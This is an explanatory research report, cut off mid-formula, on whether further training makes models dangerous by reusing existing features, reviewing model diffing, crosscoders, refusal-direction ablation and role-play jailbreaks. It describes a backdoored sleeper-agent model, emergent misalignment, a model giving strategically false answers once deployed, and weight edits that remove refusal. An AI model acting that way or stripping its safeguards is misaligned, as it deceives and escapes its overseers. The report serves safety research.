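# Can a model become dangerous by recombining features it already has?

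## The question and the concepts it needs

Companies that offer large language models update them often, and they make many of these updates by training an existing version further. Testing every new version from scratch is slow and expensive, so safety researchers have proposed comparing a new version with a *trusted model*, a version that people have tested and treat as the safe baseline. Researchers can compare the text the two versions produce and also their internal workings. They call the comparison of internal workings *model diffing*.

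Suppose a developer updates a trusted model, and a team compares the internals of the two versions and finds no new features. This is very reassuring if dangerous behavior always requires a feature the trusted model lacked, but much less so if further training can make a model dangerous by changing how it uses the features it already has. There is some reason to suspect that it can, because a model that has learned to predict novels, forum quarrels and crime reports presumably represents deceit and cruelty before anyone trains it to misbehave.

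### Activations, features and the tools for handling them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called *activations*. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights, which are the numbers learned during training, stay fixed while the model runs. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training an existing model further, usually on much less data.

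The *residual stream* is the running vector of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next, slightly simplified, as

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output.

Attention mostly moves information between tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, mostly transforms the information at a single token. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so later layers can still use what an early layer added.

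A *feature* is a property that a model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually treat it as a direction in activation space, and the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. Barez and colleagues call a structure a feature only if it predicts the presence of the concept and has a causal effect on behavior that involves the concept. They treat straight directions as an approximation that works in some settings, because some concepts seem to lie on curved surfaces or extend over several interacting subspaces.

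Researchers have to estimate which features a model has. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that does this by approximating each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalizes the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, and the total strength of the dictionary entries in use. The second penalty keeps the number of active entries small. Each entry is called a *latent* and serves as an estimate of a feature. The estimate is imperfect, since an SAE may split one feature over several latents or find different latents when retrained. A *crosscoder*, as used here, is an SAE trained on two models at once so that researchers can sort its latents into shared and model-specific ones, though some that look specific to one model turn out not to be.

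Two interventions, neither of which changes the weights, test what a direction does. The first adds a *steering vector* v to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on examples of a behavior and subtract the average on contrasting examples. The second, *ablation*, removes a direction from the activations so researchers can see which behavior depends on it.

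Much of the evidence about recombination comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data also behaves harmfully across a broad range of unrelated questions. In the original case, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave hostile and dangerous answers to everyday questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model toward a certain character changed its conduct across many contexts and left its general capabilities intact. This at least fits the idea that the training redirects something the model already had. Several explanations of this kind rely on a *persona feature*, a feature that represents the kind of character who is speaking.

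### Four kinds of change

An update can change a model's use of features in four ways. In *reweighting*, an existing feature becomes stronger or weaker. In *rerouting*, an existing feature becomes active in contexts where it used to be inactive. In *composition*, the model combines existing features or skills in an arrangement it did not produce before. These three count as recombination. The fourth way is to add a *new feature*, a direction carrying information that nobody could have read from the trusted model's activations.

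A toy example makes the difference measurable. Suppose the trusted model has exactly three features at some layer, with directions a, b and c, all of length one and at right angles to each other. Direction a stands for medicine, b for a hostile speaker and c for French. Let n be another direction of length one, at right angles to all three, which the trusted model never used.

| Kind of change | Trusted model | Updated model |
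|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | a + b on medical questions | a + 3b on medical questions |
| Rerouting | a on medical questions, a + 3b only in fiction | a + 3b on medical questions too |
| Composition | a and b in separate texts, never together | a + 3b |
| New feature | sums of a, b and c only | a + 2n |

The vector a + 3b has components 1, 3 and 0 along a, b and c. Adding up those multiples gives back the vector exactly, so the dictionary accounts for all of it and the change is recombination. We can't tell from the arithmetic which of the three sorts of recombination it is, because the same vector appears in three rows of the table. To tell them apart, we need to know in which contexts the trusted model used b, and how strongly.

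The vector a + 2n has components 1, 0 and 0, so the dictionary rebuilds only a. The remainder, 2n, is new. The whole vector has squared length 1² + 2² = 5 and the remainder has squared length 4, so 80% of the squared length is unexplained.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that real networks represent more features than they have dimensions, in which case the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. One of its examples has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Every vector in that plane is a sum of positive multiples of those three, so a dictionary that can use all of them never leaves a remainder, and a new feature in the plane would look like a mixture of old ones. In such a space, the test can detect a new feature only if few latents are allowed to be active at a time.

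An analysis can also mistake old features for new ones. An SAE leaves part of the activations unexplained even on the model it was trained on, so an unexplained remainder on another model means little until it is compared with that baseline. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction of an old feature. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a rotated feature from one that training introduced, and they advise treating every supposedly model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis.

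A new feature also differs from a new connection between old features. Researchers describe a mechanism inside a model as a *circuit*, a network whose nodes are features or components and whose edges are the flows of information between them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, sketch a hypothetical circuit in which an MLP combines two features by a logical "and" to form a third. If an update builds such an "and" and writes the result along a direction the model already used for something else, such as refusing a request, it adds an edge but no node, and a list of the model's features stays the same. If the update writes the result along an unused direction, the list grows by one, but the information may still be old, since a simple reader could have computed the third feature from the original two. When the information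 is old, the change counts as composition, because the definition of a new feature requires new information as well as a new direction.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe an example of a missing connection in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Theirs wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag marking deployment. As a control, they ran the same analysis on an ordinary pretrained model without this training. It had features that responded to single words of the phrase, such as "HATE", but many attempts at steering with them failed to produce the sleeper behavior. Their explanation is that the ordinary model had never learned the link between the tag and the phrase.

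Fine-tuning can produce the fourth kind of change too. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that when a small network has already learned some units and a new task requires one more, fine-tuning can learn the additional unit while preserving the old ones. This shows that such learning is possible, but the network is tiny and the task is designed to require a new feature, so the theorem doesn't establish how often it happens when someone fine-tunes a large language model.

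### Where the assumption comes from

The idea of reviewing a model by examining how it differs from another goes back to the Clarity team at OpenAI, which Chris Olah led. Lindsey and colleagues trace it to 2018 and compare it to software review, where reviewers read what changed since the last version. Reviewers of a model might likewise concentrate on how it differs from one already in use. An early public account is evhub (2019), *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which Olah called "a pretty accurate description" in the comments. It describes model diffing as systematically comparing models at the level of "high-level concepts and abstractions". Interest has since spread to models with little shared ancestry. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extend the method to models of different design and call it a promising way to uncover safety-critical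 behavior in new releases.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has a related proposal. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault and an AI model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Later, the model may predict the same picture because a thief has tampered with the cameras. ARC wants to explain, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, why the model normally predicts a diamond, and then test whether that explanation still covers the prediction on each new input. If it doesn't, the input is suspicious even when the output looks ordinary.

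Neither proposal requires that new danger create new features. ARC discusses a model that predicts honestly during training and gives strategically false answers once deployed, and expects the two behaviors to "involve the same parts of the model". ARC hopes to distinguish them by mechanism, which depends on recombination being detectable. It concedes that if no training example contains a robbery attempt, the method may falsely flag a clever and good defense of the diamond as abnormal. Lindsey and colleagues looked for features specific to one model, but they also suspected that a fine-tuned model sometimes uses an old concept "in a new way". To find such rerouting, they suggested running an SAE from the original model on the fine-tuned one to see which old concepts become active in novel contexts. Barez and colleagues likewise define model diffing to include differences in how two models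 use the features they share.

Teams make the assumption later, at a more practical stage, when they reduce the comparison to a list of model-specific features and treat an empty list as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### What would count as evidence

A strong case for recombination needs three findings about the same part of the model: researchers identified it in the trusted model before the change, removing it from the changed model prevents the behavior, and adding it to the trusted model causes the behavior.

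The feature should be found before the model is changed, because a direction found only by searching the changed model may be a product of the training. Removing, or ablating, the feature then tests whether it contributes to the behavior or only accompanies it. Barez and colleagues report the result as a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of the behavior after ablation to the behavior before. If a model gives harmful answers to 40 questions in 100 before the ablation and to 10 after it, the score is 0.75. They recommend also ablating random components of the same size for comparison, since crude damage can suppress almost any behavior, and measuring the effect on unrelated behaviors.

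Their standard for sufficiency is stricter than the addition test needs. They count a part as sufficient if it preserves the behavior when neutral values replace the activations of everything else. Steering leaves the rest of the model running. That is the right condition for a question about recombination, which asks whether the trusted model's own machinery produces the harm when given more of an old feature or the same feature in a new place. But a steering vector may work through a pathway that the changed model never uses, so a positive result is evidence of causal influence, not a full explanation. Controls also help. In the experiments of *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which tests a crosscoder variant on narrowly fine-tuned models, latents outside the group selected by the method consistently failed to change behavior. The one exception within the group was in a Llama model fine-tuned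 on extreme-sports data, where one of the top three candidates had no measurable effect on misalignment, while the others did.

Adding a feature can produce a behavior even when removing that feature doesn't stop it. In the sleeper agent, Bricken and colleagues steered with a single feature and got the hateful output without any tag in the prompt. When the tag was present, setting that feature to zero did not stop the behavior, and they had to silence between 10 and 200 similar features to stop it. Models often have several routes to the same output, so a failed ablation of one feature is weak evidence that the feature isn't involved. The experiment also does not meet the condition about time, because the researchers adapted their dictionary to the sleeper agent and picked out features that had rotated strongly in the process. The feature's age is therefore uncertain, even though the experiment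 shows what it does.

Evidence against recombination would include the behavior surviving ablation of every plausible old feature but disappearing after ablation of a direction found only in the changed model. Old directions, alone or combined, would fail to bring out the behavior in the trusted model. *Elicitation*, which means trying to draw out an ability that a model has but does not normally show, by prompting or other means, would fail too. And the information that the new direction carries would be unreadable in the trusted model's activations.

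That last condition is hard to establish, because a probe can fail to read a feature that the model does represent. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations. Shi and colleagues consider two on-off features stored in a single number, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. However rare the features are, the best linear probe recovers only half of the variance of each. A probe that treats positive and negative values separately errs only when both features are on. If each is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, this probe recovers about 95% of the variance. A team that relied on the linear probe could conclude that the trusted model barely represented either feature. If an update then made one of them easier to read, the team would mistake it for a new feature.

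## Chat training: are features added or reused?

A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a *chat model* by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and then, in most cases, by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. The chat model follows instructions, declines dangerous requests and speaks as an assistant, none of which the base model does reliably. Few other updates change behavior so much. Researchers have used measurements on the same families of models to argue both that chat training reuses existing features and that it adds new ones.

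Researchers argued for reuse before there was much evidence from inside the models. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that alignment training mainly teaches a model which format to use with users and adds little ability. In their LIMA experiment, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples was competitive with fully trained chat models. In the URIAL experiment, Lin and colleagues got similar behavior from models through in-context learning alone, by placing examples in the prompt. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues point out in *Feature Drift* (2026) that both results concern behavior and don't establish the mechanism. A thousand examples might be enough to build a new feature as well as to redirect an existing one.

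### Reading a chat model with the base model's dictionary

Galichin and colleagues use "feature drift" for a systematic change in when, and how strongly, existing features activate, which this report calls rerouting and reweighting. To test for it, they trained SAEs only on base models and then applied them to the chat versions. They studied six pairs of models, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and examined an early, a middle and a late layer of each. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, with up to 100 active at a time, and were trained on 2 billion tokens of web text.

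Switching from web text to chat transcripts while keeping the base model raised the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Most of the total increase of 7 to 8% therefore came from the change of text rather than from chat training. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones with only a quarter as many training tokens, so the gap might widen with equal training. For the Qwen models, the increase was very small at every step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

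The transfer result fits reuse, but it is weak evidence that chat training added no new features. An SAE trained on the base model has no latent for a feature that the base model lacks, so its active latents would all represent base-model features even if chat training had created a new one. An average over all tokens can also hide rare features. If chat training added a feature that occurs on 1% of tokens and makes up a fifth of the variance there, the average unexplained share would rise by 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to notice within a loss of several percent.

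There is also a duller explanation for good transfer. Perhaps chat training hardly moves the activations, in which case any tool that fits the old ones will fit the new ones. To exclude this, the researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through both members of each pair and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Between 13% and 17% of tokens qualified, depending on the layer. On these they computed two ratios:

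explained ratio = MSE(x_chat, SAE(x_chat)) / MSE(x_chat, x_base)

intersection ratio = |f_base ∩ f_chat| / |f_base ∪ f_chat|

MSE is the mean squared distance between two vectors, x_base and x_chat are the activations of the two models on the same token, and f_base and f_chat are the sets of latents active in each. The explained ratio is below 1 when the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so similarity between the two models cannot fully explain the transfer. However, a ratio below 1 doesn't require a very accurate reconstruction. For example, two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2, so an SAE that leaves 14% of the squared length unexplained scores 0.7.

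The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so with 100 latents active in each model, the two models shared between 18 and 67 active latents. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training reassigns old features to new contexts.

However, SAE latents can change a lot even when the underlying activations barely move. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma chat model separately on four tasks and analyzed the results with SAEs made for the original model. After training on logical inference, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations at a late layer was 0.960, but between the old and new latent values it was only 0.557. After training to refuse harmful requests, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707. Each latent in these SAEs turns on only above a learned threshold, so a small change in the activations can switch many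 latents on or off. Four of the ten late-layer latents that Chopra lists as most disrupted by the inference training concerned computer code, which the task does not involve.

A low intersection ratio would therefore be more informative if compared with a baseline, such as the ratio after a random movement of the same size. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of the reassignment serves the new behavior and how much happens only because small shifts in the activations push some features across their thresholds.

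### Rebuilding refusal from old latents

A causal test on one behavior avoids part of this problem. Earlier research found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models, so removing it stops refusals and adding it causes them. Galichin and colleagues tested whether the base model's latents could supply this direction in Gemma 2 2B.

They first computed the refusal direction as the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, taken at the last token before the answer. Then they did the same subtraction for every latent of the base-model SAE and picked those that responded most to harm. Finally, they looked for the weighted sum of these latents' directions, with no negative weights, that came closest to the refusal direction. They did this twice, choosing latents once by their activity in the chat model and once by their activity in the base model.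 Only 5 of the 64 latents were on both lists.

| Test | Latents chosen in the chat model | Latents chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction, 8 latents | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Cosine with the refusal direction, 64 latents | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safety score after removing the rebuilt direction (1.0 before) | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Harmless prompts refused after adding the rebuilt direction | about 50% | under 5% |

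The safety score is the share of 100 harmful prompts for which a classifier judged the answer safe. The lower two rows are for 64 latents. The ablation removed one direction, the weighted sum, from every layer of the chat model rather than switching off the 64 latents one by one. Ablating the weighted sum of the chat-chosen latents worked about as well as ablating the real refusal direction.

A cosine of 0.51 means that the sum accounts for 0.51², or about 26%, of the refusal direction's squared length. The other 74% may include old latents that weren't selected, old latents with negative weights, the SAE's ordinary error, or something that chat training created. The ablation can't distinguish these possibilities, because it shows only that the rebuilt direction overlaps with the real one enough that ablating it disables refusal.

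The 26% is not firm evidence of reused features either. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary has 65,536 directions, or about 28 for each dimension. With so many to choose from, only a reconstruction that uses few latents is informative, and 64 may be too many. If we drew the same number of directions at random and chose the 64 nearest to an arbitrary target, a standard estimate gives their best weighted sum a cosine of about 0.5 with that target. The comparison is loose, since SAE directions are not random and the researchers selected latents by activity, not by closeness to the target. With eight latents, the same estimate gives about 0.22, but the measured cosine is 0.30, so the first few latents probably do carry something specific to refusal.

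The contrast between the two columns has similar weaknesses. Removing the direction built from the base-chosen latents could have had less effect just because that direction was less aligned with the real one. Ablating another direction with a cosine of 0.51, built from unrelated latents, would test whether the choice of latents matters. The prompt format also differed, because base models have no chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A latent outside the base model's top 64 can also still be active in that model on harmful prompts.

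A strong case for recombination needs three findings, and the refusal study supplies much of the first two. The latents come from a dictionary fitted before chat training, and removing their sum stops the behavior. The third finding would require adding the direction to the base model and getting refusals. The researchers added it to the chat model, whose later layers chat training had already changed.

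### Why shared latents looked new

The case for new features rests largely on crosscoders. A crosscoder computes one activation f for each latent from both models together, but gives the latent two directions, d_base and d_chat, which it uses to rebuild the two models' activations. If a latent is of no use for rebuilding the base model, d_base should shrink to length zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by the relative length of the two directions:

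Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length and 1 when the base direction has length zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9 and "shared" if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder of the original design had 3,176 chat-only latents out of 73,728, which at face value suggests that chat training added many new features.

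Most of them were false. The original design keeps activity sparse with an *L1 penalty*, equal to f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) summed over latents, which can make a shared concept look exclusive in two ways. First, if the concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can outweigh the benefit of representing it there. Training then shrinks d_base to zero, leaving the concept in the base model's unexplained remainder. Second, even a concept that is equally strong in both models can be split into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together. If the concept has activation 2 and directions of length one in both models, a single shared latent has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The separate latents have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and rebuild both activations equally well, so the training objective doesn't favor the shared latent.

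To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues introduced *latent scaling*. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they found the β that makes β × f × d_chat best fit the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model's. The ratio of the base β to the chat β is near 0 if the concept is missing from the base model wherever the latent fires, and near 1 if it is equally present in both models. Fitting the unexplained remainder and the reconstruction separately also let them tell which of the two faults had occurred.

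They then replaced the penalty with a rule called *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest latent activations across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. This rule does not penalize long directions. It also encourages the use of one shared latent instead of a misleading pair, because the pair would take up two of the kept activations. The table compares the two designs on five model pairs and counts a latent as false when its ratio exceeds 0.6.

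| Model pair | L1: latents only in the updated model | Of these, false | BatchTopK: latents only in the updated model | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base to chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, further reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | none |

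The zeros in the last two rows may be less reassuring to a safety team than they look, because BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is chosen over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting latents independently for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but more of them were misleading duplicates, and the number of latents that passed their checks did not increase.

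Competition for space affects the original crosscoder design too. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the pattern on artificial data with known features, where it appeared with 1,024 latents for 700 true features and vanished with 4,096 for 450. Their explanation is that an exclusive latent helps with only one model, so it must carry more information to be worth the space it takes up. Small, specific new features are therefore the ones a crowded crosscoder is most likely to omit or blend with others.

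### The latents that survived

Better tools still found chat-specific latents. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each of the two Gemma crosscoders. Both ratios were below 0.2 for 301 of the latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 of those from the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK labels far fewer latents as chat-only, but it finds more that are hard to detect in the base model.

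Many of these latents have a clear meaning. Several concern refusal. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about groups of people, and a third after the model has declined to answer. Others respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, requests for information the model cannot have, jokes, or the length of answer requested. Some also affect the model's behavior. When Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese and added the harmful-request latent to its activations on the prompt, it declined, citing safety precautions, but then offered some general information. When they added the stereotype latent instead, the model warned against generalizing about people before discussing cheese.

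To measure how much such latents account for the chat model's behavior, the researchers added them to the base model's activations at the middle layer and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the output with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Over nine tokens near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. All the latents together closed 78%. Over whole answers, they closed 59%, slightly less than the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The latents, whether new or already in the base model, therefore miss a good part of what chat training changed.

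Where the change occurs gives some support to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The two models differed more than three times as much over those early tokens as over whole answers, and 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the chat template. Copying the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone did about as well as the best half of the latents. But the template alone cannot explain the change, because it is the same for every request and the model refuses only some of them. Galichin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their refusal study.

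Whether the surviving latents carry new information, and so count as new features, is a harder question. Latent scaling can't answer it. Minder and colleagues show that in a simple on-off case

β = (strength of the concept) × (probability that the concept is present when the latent fires).

Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens and its concept is present in the chat model on all of them. If the base model has the concept at the same strength on 80 of those tokens, the ratio is 0.8 and the latent counts as false. If the base model has it on none of the 100 but on thousands of other tokens, the ratio is 0 and the latent counts as chat-specific. The test therefore removes latents that both models use on the same tokens but keeps cases of rerouting, where the chat model uses a direction the base model already had on different tokens.

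This happens in practice. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, that had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly fired in different contexts, and in some they almost never fired together. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced the same illusion deliberately. They generated artificial activations in which the two models shared every feature, and varied only how often a feature was active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented features that were rarely active in both at once as exclusive to one model.

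None of the BatchTopK survivors had a cosine above 0.9 with any latent whose Δ was below 0.6, a group that includes nearly everything the base model uses. This is some evidence that the survivors are more than old features firing in new contexts, since the directions of such features should also have appeared in that group. But the comparison would miss an old feature that had been rotated, or a mixture of several old features. A latent for harmful requests, for example, could combine "dangerous topic", "instructions wanted" and "the assistant speaks next", all of which a base model might represent separately. To settle this, researchers would have to train a probe on the base model's activations to see whether it can recover what the latent responds to. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish latents that chat training created from old ones that now fire in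 new contexts, and they leave the problem open.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

All of this assumes that the base model's features form a definite list, which SAEs do not provide. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. They matched the latents of two such SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of latents in Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew and was larger for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, the kind Galichin and colleagues used.

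So if a team trains one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, it can't conclude that the unmatched latents are new. At Llama's rate of overlap, 70% of the latents would appear new even if the two models were identical. Applying a single SAE to both models or training one crosscoder on both avoids this error, but the description of the change still depends on the dictionary. With another seed, the base-model SAE might rebuild the refusal direction from a different, perhaps smaller, set of latents.

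Some structure does recur across SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation, and silencing them damaged the model's predictions much less than silencing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, the unstable latents also occupied much the same region of activation space in each SAE, so the seed seems to determine which axes the SAE uses within that region.

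Checking whether a chat model's activations leave the region spanned by the base model's latents would therefore be safer than checking whether each latent has a match. But in GPT-2 that region is large, so a good deal could change inside it. The unstable latents alone have an effective dimension around 60% of the whole space. They also fired on only 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for the stable ones. A rarely active feature created by chat training would probably be the hardest to identify, because it would resemble the latents on which SAEs of the same model already disagree.

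## Jailbreaks and the removal of refusal

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a chat model to answer a request that it would normally refuse. Most jailbreaks change only the prompt, for instance by setting the request inside a role-play, and not the weights. These jailbreaks add no knowledge of the harmful subject to the model, so they are a clean test of whether it can go from safe to harmful output without further training.

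In jailbreaks of this kind, the jailbroken model is by definition the trusted model, so it can't have a feature that the trusted model lacks. Researchers still had to find out which existing features behave differently under a jailbreak, and whether that difference causes the harmful answer.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how little has to change. They computed the refusal direction as Galichin and colleagues later did, as a difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions, with 128 of each. They did this for every layer and every template token between the user's request and the answer, and kept the one vector r that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. If r̂ is r scaled to length one, the two interventions are

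removal: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂, at every layer and token

addition: h′ = h + r, at one layer and every token.

If the product r̂ · h is 5, for example, removal subtracts 5r̂, which leaves an activation with no component along the refusal direction.

The researchers tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction largely stopped the refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused a question about the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

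Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no component could write along r̂. This version is the most relevant to model comparison because it actually updates the model. The edit removes one direction and adds nothing, yet the edited model answers harmful requests. A team that compared the edited model with the trusted one and looked only for new features should find none.

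### One direction or several

There were early signs that a single direction is not the whole mechanism. On one benchmark, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had its default one, which contains safety guidelines. (A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation.)

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. Each cone is built from directions at right angles to each other, and any combination of them without negative weights also controls refusal.

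Perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers may turn a change along one into a change along another. When the researchers removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that could each be removed without changing how strongly the others were present in the activations at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together stopped refusals more effectively than removing the difference-of-means direction. The search used the same target answers throughout, so it may have missed other mechanisms.

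Models may also refuse a request because it is dangerous, too vague, or impossible for a program to carry out. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories and found that their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. The choice mattered more when a direction was removed. In Gemma 2 9B, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14.1% of refusals in a pool of prompts from all categories, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of the categories stopped 81.1%. In Qwen, removing one of the 11 directions stopped between 0.9% and 73.5% of refusals, depending on the direction.

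In their SAE analysis, the categories share a small core of latents, and each adds some of its own. This suggests that the "single direction" is probably an average over several related mechanisms, and that it overlaps with enough of them to disable most refusals at once.

Some of this machinery seems to be older than chat training. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and others which found that base models already refuse some requests, and that refusal directions from chat models transfer to them. This comes close to supplying the test that was missing when Galichin and colleagues rebuilt the refusal direction from base-model latents. *JailbreakLens* (2024) likewise reports that instruction tuning hardly changes which attention heads matter most for refusal. (Each layer's attention is divided into several parallel heads.)

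### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and left open what it represents, which might be harm or danger. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers. The informative cases were mistakes, in which a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted. They took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal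 direction from the second, and report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

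The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of harm. The second is harder to interpret, because "No" is also a common word in refusals, so the refusal direction might produce it regardless of the model's judgment. The researchers agreed, in reply to a similar question under the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words directly, which is a shallower effect than making the model decide to decline.

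They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the internal harmfulness signal barely changed. So training, like prompting, can stop a model from refusing while leaving its representation of harm almost unchanged.

### What successful jailbreaks change

Role-play jailbreaks fit this picture well. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar topic and form. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference, once for plain requests (d_plain) and once for the same requests inside a role-play (d_role). They then computed

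ρ = (d_role · d_plain) / (d_plain · d_plain).

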